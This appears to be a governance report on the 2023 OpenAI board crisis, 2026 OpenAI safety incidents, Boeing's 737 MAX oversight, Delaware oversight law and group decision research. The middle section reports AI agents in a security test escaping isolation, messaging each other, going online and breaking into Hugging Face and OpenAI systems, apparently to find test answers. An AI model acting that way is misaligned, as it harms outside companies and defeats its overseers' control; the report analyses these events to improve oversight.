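On **Sunday 19 November**, D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to an arrangement for Altman's return, but Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told him that the arrangement would not work. Murati, who had become interim chief executive when the board removed Altman, had tried to reverse his removal by rehiring him. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and Monday morning. Altman asked whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said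 yes.

The board refused to accept this. In a statement that day, it stood by the dismissal and said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Murati told Altman that the talks were going "directionally very bad". The directors had explained their reasons to her and wanted another chief executive in place that night. They chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Altman asked why they had spent the weekend saying they wanted him back, so the directors had apparently been less united in private than in their statement.

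On **Monday 20 November**, Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. Nadella testified that he had feared they would start a competitor, and had wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology". Lightcap estimated that paying the employees for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. If Microsoft had agreed to pay, employees could have followed Altman without losing the value of their shares.

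Employees then threatened in a letter to do that. Murati signed first, and more than 750 employees, nearly the whole workforce, eventually signed. They objected to how the board had dismissed Altman and to its decision to replace Murati. Early that morning, Murati had told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were "close to having the board resign" and that Sutskever had signed too. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and that he threatened to leave unless the board resigned.

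Altman testified that he was willing to return only if the old board left and its replacement was stable and would work with him, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board and hired a law firm to review the dismissal.

Three days after losing his job, Altman had more influence over who would supervise him than he had had as a director. Microsoft had no vote, but Altman consulted its executives on who should join the new board. Scott responded to one candidate, the former head of Google Cloud Diane Greene, with a "strong, strong no", as GeekWire reported from the trial exhibits. Nadella agreed in court that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 people and vetoed at least two, though he described their input as suggestions.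 Only one of the 14, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later became a director, according to Lopatto (2026) in The Verge's live blog. Altman had proposed Taylor before the crisis, and McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor's ability to judge Altman impartially.

### Why Sutskever and Murati changed sides

Sutskever said he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed". His opinion of Altman does not seem to have changed. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, and he avoided the internet for most of the weekend. The Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* reports that in court he described supporting Altman's return as a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt.

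He also had shares at risk that were worth about $4 billion at the time, judging by the difference between Lightcap's two estimates. He testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he had not been concerned about losing them. Outsiders cannot tell how much the money influenced him, and a threat to the company's survival would have alarmed him whether he cared about the mission or the money.

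The board had four members after it removed Altman and Brockman, so the other three could still outvote Sutskever when he reversed his position. But he was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, and he had led the case against Altman. After he signed the letter, no senior figure inside the company was defending the decision.

Murati's position is harder to explain. At the trial she stood by her criticisms of Altman but called them "completely management related". She said that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that the board's process was not transparent and could not be trusted. She may have thought that Altman managed badly, and told the directors so, without wanting them to dismiss him. If so, the directors wrongly took her complaints as support for his dismissal. Toner called her "remarkably passive", which fits how she treated the board's decision in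 front of her team, but her messages show that by Sunday evening she was working for Altman's return.

### Three readings of the decision

Sutskever believes that the board was right about Altman but handled the dismissal badly. He testified in May 2026 that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence. He also criticised his colleagues for rushing, being inexperienced and accepting poor legal advice. His criticism also applies to himself, because he wrote the memo without checking it and voted with the others.

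Altman says the board was wrong in substance and attributes his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Taylor, who now chairs the board, testified that Altman had been "forthright" with him and the other directors. Taylor's testimony is useful evidence about Altman's conduct in the years since, but it cannot show how Altman treated a different board in 2023.

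In his testimony, Nadella called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said that he never got clarity about what Altman had done. He never heard the evidence, so he cannot say whether the directors were right, but his complaint shows how poorly they had prepared their most important partner.

Toner and McCauley come closest to arguing that the decision was sound and that others overpowered the board. They have defended their reasons for distrusting Altman, and in their testimony they put much of the blame for what followed on other people. Toner pointed to Murati's silence, and McCauley to the calls that Altman and Brockman were reportedly making to staff. Shivon Zilis, a former director whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, went further, recalling that Nadella said during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". She found the control this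 implied "terrifying". Nadella said he had only been trying to reassure people that everything would not collapse if OpenAI disappeared.

The former directors have only partly answered the charge that they acted hastily. If Altman was misleading them, they had good reason not to warn him weeks in advance, but that does not excuse leaving the memo unchecked or choosing a successor who would not defend them. Altman's answer is also incomplete. Misunderstandings might explain the disputed conversations about Kwon and McCauley, but they do not explain why the directors learned about ChatGPT and the startup fund from other people. There is strong evidence that he kept his board poorly informed. It is less clear whether he deliberately lied, because that evidence comes from private conversations that the witnesses still dispute.

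### Where better deliberation could have helped

The directors could have fixed the weakest parts of their evidence in a few days. Kwon could have told them what he had said to Altman about GPT-4 Turbo, and Lightcap could have confirmed or corrected the story about Y Combinator. To avoid a leak before the vote, they could first have used the same four votes to put Altman on leave temporarily. A lawyer could then have interviewed witnesses openly and heard Altman's side. Altman might still have phoned his supporters, and the staff might still have revolted. But a request to wait for the facts is easier for employees to accept than a final decision announced without any.

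The directors could also have avoided the failure over Murati with almost no effort by asking her, before signing, whether she would serve as interim chief executive and tell the staff why she had raised her concerns. If she had refused, they would have learned on Thursday that they needed someone else, and might have doubted whether she supported the dismissal.

Better discussion would probably also have exposed the disagreement between Toner and Sutskever. They voted together to remove Altman without settling how much damage to the company they would accept. Toner was apparently prepared to lose the company, while Sutskever was not. If they had asked each other beforehand what they would do if most of the staff threatened to leave, Sutskever might have voted differently, and there was no majority for removal without him.

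The directors could only partly control the staff revolt. They could have foreseen it and prepared a fuller explanation, which might have kept some employees from signing the letter. But employees were free to leave, and many admired Altman. Their shares were also worth billions only if the company survived, and the directors could offer them nothing comparable.

Better deliberation would have helped the board least against Microsoft. If the directors had explained their reasons properly to Nadella, he might have been slower to take Altman's side. But he would still have wanted to keep the researchers whose technology Microsoft depended on, and he could hire them without the board's permission. To resist that, the board would have needed more power, for example from another source of money and computing, or from a leader whom the researchers would follow instead of Altman. The board tried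 to find such leaders in a single weekend through its talks with Anthropic.

On Monday, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had the votes to refuse Altman's terms. They could have kept legal control of OpenAI, but most of the people who made it valuable would probably have left.

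## Halting a product: OpenAI in 2026 and Boeing in 2018–2019

The directors who dismissed Altman had dealt with him in person for years, but directors who must decide whether to halt a product usually have less direct knowledge of the facts. Engineers hold most of the evidence, and it reaches the board through managers who built the product and want to sell it. At OpenAI in 2026, a series of security incidents tested a board committee that had the power to stop releases. After one of Boeing's new airliners crashed in 2018, the company's directors did not consider grounding the model until a second one crashed, according to a court's later account.

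Outsiders know much more about Boeing's board than about OpenAI's committee. Boeing's shareholders used their legal right to inspect company records to obtain hundreds of thousands of pages, including directors' emails. Most public information about the committee comes from OpenAI's own announcements and from one director's testimony in a lawsuit about something else.

### The delays that OpenAI's committee requested

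In that testimony, on 12 May 2026, Zico Kolter described the committee's two formal requests for a delay. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee requested more data "prior to final review", so the committee seems to do much of its work shortly before a release. The model mainly responsible for that summer's most serious incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review of releases might never have covered it.

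According to OpenAI's later reconstruction, 12 May also happened to be the day an AI agent (a copy of a model that works through a task on its own) in one of the company's training runs first left a message for other agents on an internal server. Kolter's testimony therefore doesn't cover how the committee handled the events that followed.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access, but they communicated with one another, got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). They also broke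 into some of OpenAI's own systems.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

Employees had seen parts of the problem much earlier:

- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
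- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal server, responders found that someone had taken control of it. They rebuilt the server, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the response in early July. One team's observations from May had not reached the people handling a related emergency six weeks later, even though those people were far closer to the work than any director. OpenAI also wrote there that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report it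 published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have".

OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the safety committee about these warnings before the break-in, and Not For Private Gain could not find out. The warnings did not reach the people leading the company's response, so the committee probably did not hear of them either.

Halting would have been least disruptive on 27 June. Stopping one test would have lost the company some data and delayed it by a few days, so even a small chance of serious harm would have justified stopping. The decision didn't need the board, but the staff on call had to judge an unfamiliar kind of event, apparently without clear rules on when to escalate. OpenAI has since reversed the default for its most severe alerts. Responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

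### Who ordered the pauses

Management took the first steps after the discovery. Staff began stopping the tests on 19 July, and the company then locked away the research model. It also paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the safety committee on the new controls, and that the committee would oversee the review of the incident. Briefing a committee on controls already in place is different from asking it to approve them. OpenAI did not say when the briefings began.

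A second concern arose on 7 August. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning roughly that it could attack well-defended systems without human help. The company slowed Astra's development, as its safety framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for what it does. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, then restarted it on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed that Astra was at the critical level but judged the safeguards good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

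These August and September announcements attribute every decision to "we" and never mention the committee. The best evidence of how OpenAI divided responsibility is in the technical report, which describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, while the committee "provides independent Board-level oversight". The most likely reading is that management decided on the summer pauses and the committee supervised, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

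On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). Then a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This second pause began only 23 days after the large training run had restarted under stricter controls.

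In late September the company also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the decision came during a wider push within the industry to slow down until safety measures caught up. That pressure makes it harder to tell how much, if at all, the committee contributed to the decision.

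| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who decided | The committee's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 12 May | Two models delayed | The committee made formal requests | Kolter's testimony |
| 27 June | Test continued after an alert | On-call staff | Unknown |
| From 19 July | Tests stopped and research work restricted | Staff and management | Received briefings on the new controls |
| July to August | Two-week training pause; largest run held until 28 August | Probably management | Unknown |
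| From 7 August | Parts of Astra's development and release delayed | Probably management, under the safety framework | Unknown |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models paused | Unclear | Unknown |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Unclear | Unknown |

OpenAI stopped valuable work several times, which it said greatly set back its research, and no public evidence suggests that anyone forced it to. The committee's power to stop managers who want to continue therefore remains untested. Managers may be cautious on their own, or they may stop because they expect the committee to make them. Both explanations fit the known facts equally well, but which one is true would make a big difference to how the company behaved under a less cautious chief executive.

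Decisions to restart deserve as much attention as decisions to halt. On 7 July, after fixing what they thought was the problem, staff resumed the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but its announcement gave the committee no role in either decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. If the committee received the documents from the earlier stages, it would learn about models like the July prototype long before anyone considered releasing them.

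### Whether a part-time committee can keep up

These incidents gave Not For Private Gain more reason to doubt that a part-time committee without its own staff could oversee the company. It asked OpenAI to disclose how the committee learned of each incident, how the committee responded, and how much money, staff and access to OpenAI's technology the committee has. It wanted specific numbers so that outsiders could track them from year to year. It also asked whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

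Part of the group's case rests on a lack of public evidence, which is weak support because companies rarely publish how they staff board committees. The events of the summer are stronger support. If the company's own security leaders did not understand what another team had seen, a few directors meeting occasionally would have had little chance of discovering it.

Changes among the people who assess risks for the company make the committee's task harder. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the break-in. The Financial Times then reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if OpenAI is right, directors who rely on such a team need to know who leads it and whether its work has changed.

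OpenAI has partly answered the criticism in its public statements. It pointed to the committee's briefings and its oversight of the review, and it brought in outside experts. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's account of the break-in, while METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, studied how the models had behaved and published their own findings. Christiano's appointment in September gave the committee a second expert in AI. However, OpenAI's statements do not address the question about permanent staff. The outside experts worked for the company's investigation, and it is not clear whether they reported to the committee.

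Directors who tried to supervise every alert would slow the response. An engineer on call can stop a test in minutes, while a committee might need a day to arrange a meeting and would understand the problem less well. The committee's proper job is to find out when managers are repeatedly misjudging alerts, so it must hear about cases in which they decided not to stop a test.

### Boeing between the two crashes

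On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The aircraft was a 737 MAX, the newest version of Boeing's best-selling airliner. A program in the flight controls had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave it the wrong angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had left the program out of the pilots' manual.

The fullest account of the board's response is Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn's 2021 opinion in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a case in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, accusing the directors of failing to oversee safety. Zurn was deciding whether the case could proceed, so she had to accept the shareholders' factual allegations as true. Many of these came from Boeing's own records, but the parties settled before trial, so no court tested them.

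On this account, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Its audit committee dealt with risk, mostly financial risk. The directors did not set aside regular time for safety, and no rule required managers to report to them about it. Management's occasional reports contained mostly favourable or strategic information. Employees had raised safety concerns inside Boeing, but these did not reach the board.

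After the crash, Boeing's directors depended for information on Dennis Muilenburg, who was both chief executive and chairman. He first wrote to them about the crash roughly a week later. In mid-November the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about the flight-control program. The directors now had a source other than management, but they asked management whether to believe the report, and Muilenburg assured them that the aircraft was safe.

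The directors held their first call about the crash on 23 November, the day after Thanksgiving, and attendance was optional. They first met formally in December, at a meeting that was already scheduled. In February 2019 they considered an internal investigation but decided to wait until regulators had finished theirs. Zurn concluded that the board had treated the crash as a publicity and litigation problem rather than as a reason to examine the aircraft's safety.

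Managers had some basis for thinking they could keep the aircraft in service, because Boeing had issued instructions to pilots and was preparing a software fix. But in December 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrected it. A House of Representatives committee published that estimate a year later. Passengers flew on the aircraft every day while the directors waited, so waiting did not preserve their options as delaying a launch would have.

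On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed and killed 157 people. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft within two days, while Muilenburg called President Trump to argue that it was safe. The FAA grounded it on 13 March.

David Calhoun, the board's lead director, later told reporters that the directors had considered grounding the aircraft after the first crash, and that they had met within 24 hours of the second crash to discuss grounding and had recommended it. Zurn treated all these statements as false. If the directors discussed grounding at all, regulators were already acting by then.

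Boeing's board created a temporary committee on aircraft safety in April 2019 and a permanent one in August. It dismissed Muilenburg in December and chose Calhoun to replace him. US airlines could not fly the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing about $20 billion. The directors had never considered grounding the plane in November 2018, when a grounding might have been shorter and would have prevented the second crash.

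### The duty to monitor

Delaware law let the shareholders challenge the directors for not knowing enough. Directors of a Delaware company owe it a duty of loyalty, which includes acting in good faith. In *Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen reasoned that good faith requires directors to try to set up a system that gives them the information they need to supervise the company. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into payments to doctors. Allen approved a modest settlement with its directors and called the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

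The Delaware Supreme Court later said that directors breach the duty if they make no good-faith attempt to create a reporting system, or if they have one but consciously ignore its warnings. Carelessness is not enough in either case, because shareholders must show that the directors knew they were failing to do their job. For years, judges dismissed most such claims before trial.

In June 2019, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries proceed. The company had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people had died. Its board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure for managers to report on it, although managers had received warnings. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Blue Bell argued that it had followed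 food regulations and that inspectors had visited its factories, but neither fact showed that the directors themselves had tried to monitor safety.

Zurn applied the same test to Boeing and allowed the claim against the directors on both grounds. The board had no committee, no regular discussion and no required reports on aircraft safety, and she inferred from the directors' emails that they knew they should have had a system for overseeing it. She also treated the Lion Air crash as a warning, or "red flag", that they had chosen to ignore. In November 2021 the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience and to create an ombudsperson programme for employees with concerns.

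OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware companies, and a court could reasonably regard the safety of their models as mission critical. OpenAI's oversight looks much better on paper than Boeing's did, because OpenAI has a safety committee that receives briefings and reviews releases. A claim that its directors made no attempt to monitor safety would therefore probably fail. A claim that they ignored warnings would depend on what information reached them. If nobody told the directors about the events of May and June, they could not have consciously ignored those events. Directors with a weak reporting system can therefore face less legal risk than directors with a good one, provided that the weak system was an honest attempt to monitor safety.

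That protection weakened on 21 July. Since then, OpenAI's directors have known that its models can escape a test and attack another company, much as Boeing's directors knew after October 2018 that a 737 MAX had crashed. If a similar event caused serious harm, a court would examine what OpenAI's directors had asked for and decided since 21 July.

The duty has other limits. It exists mainly to protect the company and its shareholders, so a hospital attacked by an AI model could not use it to sue the directors. Delaware judges have also been more willing to apply it when a company broke the law than when it took a business risk that went wrong. California law has made that difference less important for AI developers. Not For Private Gain points out that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published safety framework, so ignoring the framework can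 now be illegal as well as unwise.

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery extended the duty to senior managers, holding that they must respond to red flags in their own area, including by reporting them upwards. The ruling gives a head of safety a legal reason to tell the board about a serious problem even if the chief executive would prefer to wait, but it doesn't provide a way to do so.

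### Reports that should reach directors directly

At both companies, the problem began before anyone asked the board for a decision. A person or team inside the company received part of the relevant information and judged that nothing more needed to happen. Directors cannot correct such judgements if they see only what managers choose to escalate.

Congress addressed a version of this problem for company accounts after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. It required the audit committees of listed companies to hire and supervise the external auditor, who reports directly to them. The committees must also have a confidential channel for employees' complaints about accounting, and they can hire their own advisers at the company's expense. Boeing's directors therefore had an independent way to learn about false accounts in 2018, but they had no similar way to learn that an aircraft was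 dangerous.

An AI developer could give its safety committee the same kind of access. Four types of report matter most, and each should go to the committee at the same time as it goes to the chief executive:

- **Serious incidents.** The head of incident response should report these even when they involve a research model that nobody plans to release, and especially when staff saw a possible escape and chose not to stop the test.
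- **Internal safety recommendations.** At OpenAI, the committee should receive the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations in their original form, and learn whenever management rejects one.
- **Plans to restart after a halt.** These should explain what went wrong, what has changed, and what evidence shows that the change works.
- **Concerns from employees and outsiders.** These include complaints from staff, findings by auditors and regulators, and notices from companies that a model may have harmed.

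If the reports went to both recipients at once, the chief executive would see them but could not filter them. This would also avoid the problem OpenAI's directors had in 2023, when they could not ask witnesses for facts without risking a leak. Employees who regularly report to directors can answer questions without revealing that anything unusual is happening.

Too many reports could make such a channel useless. CBS News, citing Axios, reported that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, more than any committee could read. The company would need a severity threshold, but managers could keep incidents below it by rating them as minor. To catch this, the committee's own staff could check a random sample of cases just below the threshold. Directors with other jobs are unlikely to do this, which is another reason to give the committee staff.

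A report that arrives on time may still change nothing. OpenAI's responders on 27 June knew far more than a director would have, and they still decided the test could continue. Boeing's directors read a serious accusation in a newspaper and accepted the chief executive's reassurance. A useful report must therefore include the decision and the strongest reason to decide differently. Directors also need someone outside the product's chain of command who can tell them whether the explanation they are given makes sense.

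In 2019 Boeing created a safety organisation with a direct line to the new board committee, and had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of each business. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The next month, experts whom the FAA had appointed at Congress's request reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and other employees on safety culture. Employees still had to trust the new channel to the board enough to use it. Directors can help by meeting safety staff regularly without the chief executive present, because an engineer who has never spoken to a director is unlikely to call one during a crisis.

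## How groups decide under threat

Once the right reports reach them, directors have to combine what they know into a decision, often in a hurry. Psychologists and management researchers have described four ways groups go wrong at this point. The four have different causes, so a remedy for one may not work for another, though people often call all of them groupthink.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | How it might look in a boardroom |
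|---|---|---|
| Hidden-profile failure | Members discuss the facts they all know, and the facts that each holds alone don't affect the decision | Directors agree quickly, all citing the same briefing from management |
| Group polarisation | Discussion moves members further in the direction they already leaned | Directors who arrived worried leave certain |
| Threat rigidity | Members under threat take in less information, leave control to fewer people and fall back on familiar responses | The chair and one colleague settle the matter by phone, the way they handled the last crisis |
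| Groupthink | Members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop testing their plan | A director with doubts keeps quiet to avoid spoiling a consensus |

### Facts that stay with one person

A hidden profile is a problem whose best answer a group can find only by pooling facts that each member holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose a student president from several fictional candidates. When every member had all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When they divided the facts so that each member's share made a weaker candidate look better, only 18% did, although the members of each group still had all the facts between them.

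Part of the reason is that any member can raise a fact that everyone knows, while a fact known to only one member goes unheard unless that person raises it. A fact may also come up without affecting the decision. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, reviewed evidence that people trust a fact more when others can confirm it, and find it more relevant when it supports what they already prefer. Groups also often don't discuss the facts at all, because members say which option they favour and stop once they see that they agree.

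Suppose a board of four must decide whether to halt a model. The directors know eight facts between them, and each fact deserves equal weight:

| Fact | Favours | Known to |
|---|---|---|
| The model passed its safety tests | Continuing | All four |
| Large customers depend on it | Continuing | All four |
| A rival will launch a similar model next week | Continuing | All four |
| An outside researcher has complained about its behaviour | Halting | All four |
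| The safety tests used an earlier version | Halting | Director A |
| A customer caught the model using a stolen password | Halting | Director B |
| The head of security asked for a two-week delay | Halting | Director C |
| An insurer has refused to cover the model | Halting | Director D |

All the directors know the same three reasons to continue, and each knows two reasons to halt. An immediate vote would therefore be unanimous for continuing, even though the directors together know five reasons to halt.

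Discussion may not help the directors much. Suppose each director has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows. A fact known to all four then has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, and a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. Halting looks better to a director only after he or she hears at least two of the three facts that only colleagues hold, which has a 22% chance of happening. If the chair asks each director what he or she knows that the others may not, and this raises the 30% to 70%, the chance of hearing at least two of those facts rises to 78%.

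The example makes the board's job look easier than it is, because the directors have all the facts they need. Real directors get most of their information from the same management papers, and an employee who isn't at the meeting often has the missing fact. At OpenAI in July 2026, one team's observations had not even reached the staff handling the emergency.

The hidden-profile failure has held up better than any other finding in this field. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full facts. Groups decided better when they mentioned more of their unshared facts, and this mattered more than how much of the conversation those facts took up. Meeting in person or by computer made no difference,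 so a board that meets by video call is probably no worse off in this respect.

### What disagreement changes

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether groups pool their facts better when members disagree at the start. They had 447 students in Germany work in groups of three, with each group acting as a committee choosing a pilot for long-distance flights. Technical problems with the video recordings left 135 groups to analyse.

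Each of four candidates had ten attributes. Candidate C was the best, with seven good and three bad, while A, B and D each had four good and six bad. Every student in a group saw all the good attributes of A, B and D but only two of the six bad ones, a different two for each student. For C, every student saw all three bad attributes and the same good one, and the other six good ones were divided equally among the group. To each student, C therefore appeared to have the fewest good attributes and the most bad ones. In a preliminary test, 87% of students with the full facts chose C, but only 11% of students with a partial set did.

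After studying their sheets for 25 minutes, the students handed them in and privately named their favourite candidate. The researchers then formed groups with different patterns of agreement. They told every group that each member had some facts the others lacked and that one candidate was clearly the best.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
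| Members had all the facts | 100% |
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two preferred one wrong candidate, the third another | 28% |
| Each preferred a different wrong candidate | 25% |
| Two preferred the same wrong candidate, the third the best one | 65% |
| Two preferred different wrong candidates, the third the best one | 59% |

Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and brought up 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One group that agreed mentioned no facts. Most of the improvement came from more discussion of C, the candidate few had wanted.

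The evidence for including someone who already holds the right view is much stronger than the evidence for disagreement alone. With such a member, 26 of 42 groups succeeded. When all members started out wrong, 12 of 46 groups that disagreed succeeded, compared with 2 of 28 that agreed. If disagreement made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 23. Stasser and Titus looked for this effect earlier and found none, although Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that few of those groups had disagreed as the design intended. In Klocke's experiment, disagreement improved decisions in groups without training.

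The members of these groups held the views they argued for, so the experiment did not test whether a devil's advocate, who is assigned to argue against the preferred option, would have the same effect.

Teaching people about the problem seems to help less. After Klocke explained the biases to groups and had them do an exercise that demonstrated one, they discussed more facts but decided no better. Other researchers told members to pool their facts before stating any preference. Klocke found two such studies that measured the quality of decisions, and it improved in only one. Some direct evidence does support holding preferences back. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described experiments in which people paid less attention to the facts and were worse at finding the best candidate if they first heard which one the others preferred. A chair who opens by asking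 each director for a view on the halt may cause the same problem.

### Discussion that makes people more extreme

Group polarisation can occur even when members share everything they know. Moscovici and Zavalloni found in 1969 that French school students who liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, while their unfavourable opinions of Americans became harsher. When most members lean one way, most of the arguments they hear support that side, and each member will hear some that are new to them. Members may also adjust their views to seem at least as committed as their colleagues. Experiments support both explanations, though new arguments seem to have the larger effect.

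*Deliberating about Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) is the most useful test for this report, and it studied adults instead of students. It recruited more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service and formed over 500 mock juries of six. The jurors judged a case alone, then together. When they rated how severely to punish a company, discussion made lenient juries more lenient and severe juries more severe. When they set damages in dollars, discussion generally raised the awards, and in 27% of juries the award matched or exceeded the highest figure any member had proposed beforehand.

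Polarisation can help a group that already leans the right way, because it moves the group further in that direction. But it is dangerous because members feel more confident without having learned anything from outside the group. The four OpenAI directors who discussed Altman in secret in 2023 each already had complaints about him, so polarisation could well have occurred. Nobody recorded how sure each of them was at the start, so this can't be checked. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) describes a more aggressive version among President Nixon's advisers, who competed to propose more extreme action against their enemies.

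### Threat and time pressure

Threat rigidity describes how danger affects a group, whether or not its members agree. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) proposes that under threat, people pay attention to fewer sources of information and control passes to fewer people, usually those at the top. Both effects push the group towards the response it knows best, which may work well in a familiar emergency but badly when the problem is new.

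The theory comes from a review of earlier research, and the review did not test it. The Boeing board's response to the first 737 MAX crash fits the theory, because the directors treated the crash as a publicity and litigation problem, which companies know how to handle. But they had also paid little attention to aircraft safety before the crash, so ordinary neglect explains their behaviour at least as well as threat does.

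In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) tested the part of the theory about control. They recruited 78 men at a US Navy technical school and paired each with a partner he saw only on video. Some men believed the partner was a lieutenant who outranked them, and others believed he was a seaman of lower rank. For each of 25 pairs of checkerboard patterns, the man chose the pattern with more white, saw his partner's choice and then made a final decision. The researchers arranged for the partner to disagree most of the time. To create stress, they told some men that tear gas would enter the room during the task and that the team's score would depend on them alone.

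Under stress, both the lower-ranking and the higher-ranking men gave way more often. The lower-ranking men kept their own answer in 57% of disagreements without stress and 41% with it, and the higher-ranking men in 73% and 60%. If stress concentrated control at the top, the higher-ranking men should have given way less often. Driskell and Salas concluded that stress makes leaders more receptive to others, but that is probably too hopeful for a board. The patterns had no right answer and the partner gave no reasons, so the men may have just lost confidence. A frightened and unsure chief executive may accept bad advice as readily as good advice.

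Other experiments on threat have produced conflicting results. Three studies in *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* found that people who felt threatened during a disagreement held on to their first opinions more rigidly than people who saw it as a challenge. In a simulated conflict between groups in *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict*, large increases in perceived threat were associated with worse problem-solving. But Turner and Pratkanis (1998) noted in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* that threat had rarely affected groups in the laboratory studies they reviewed.

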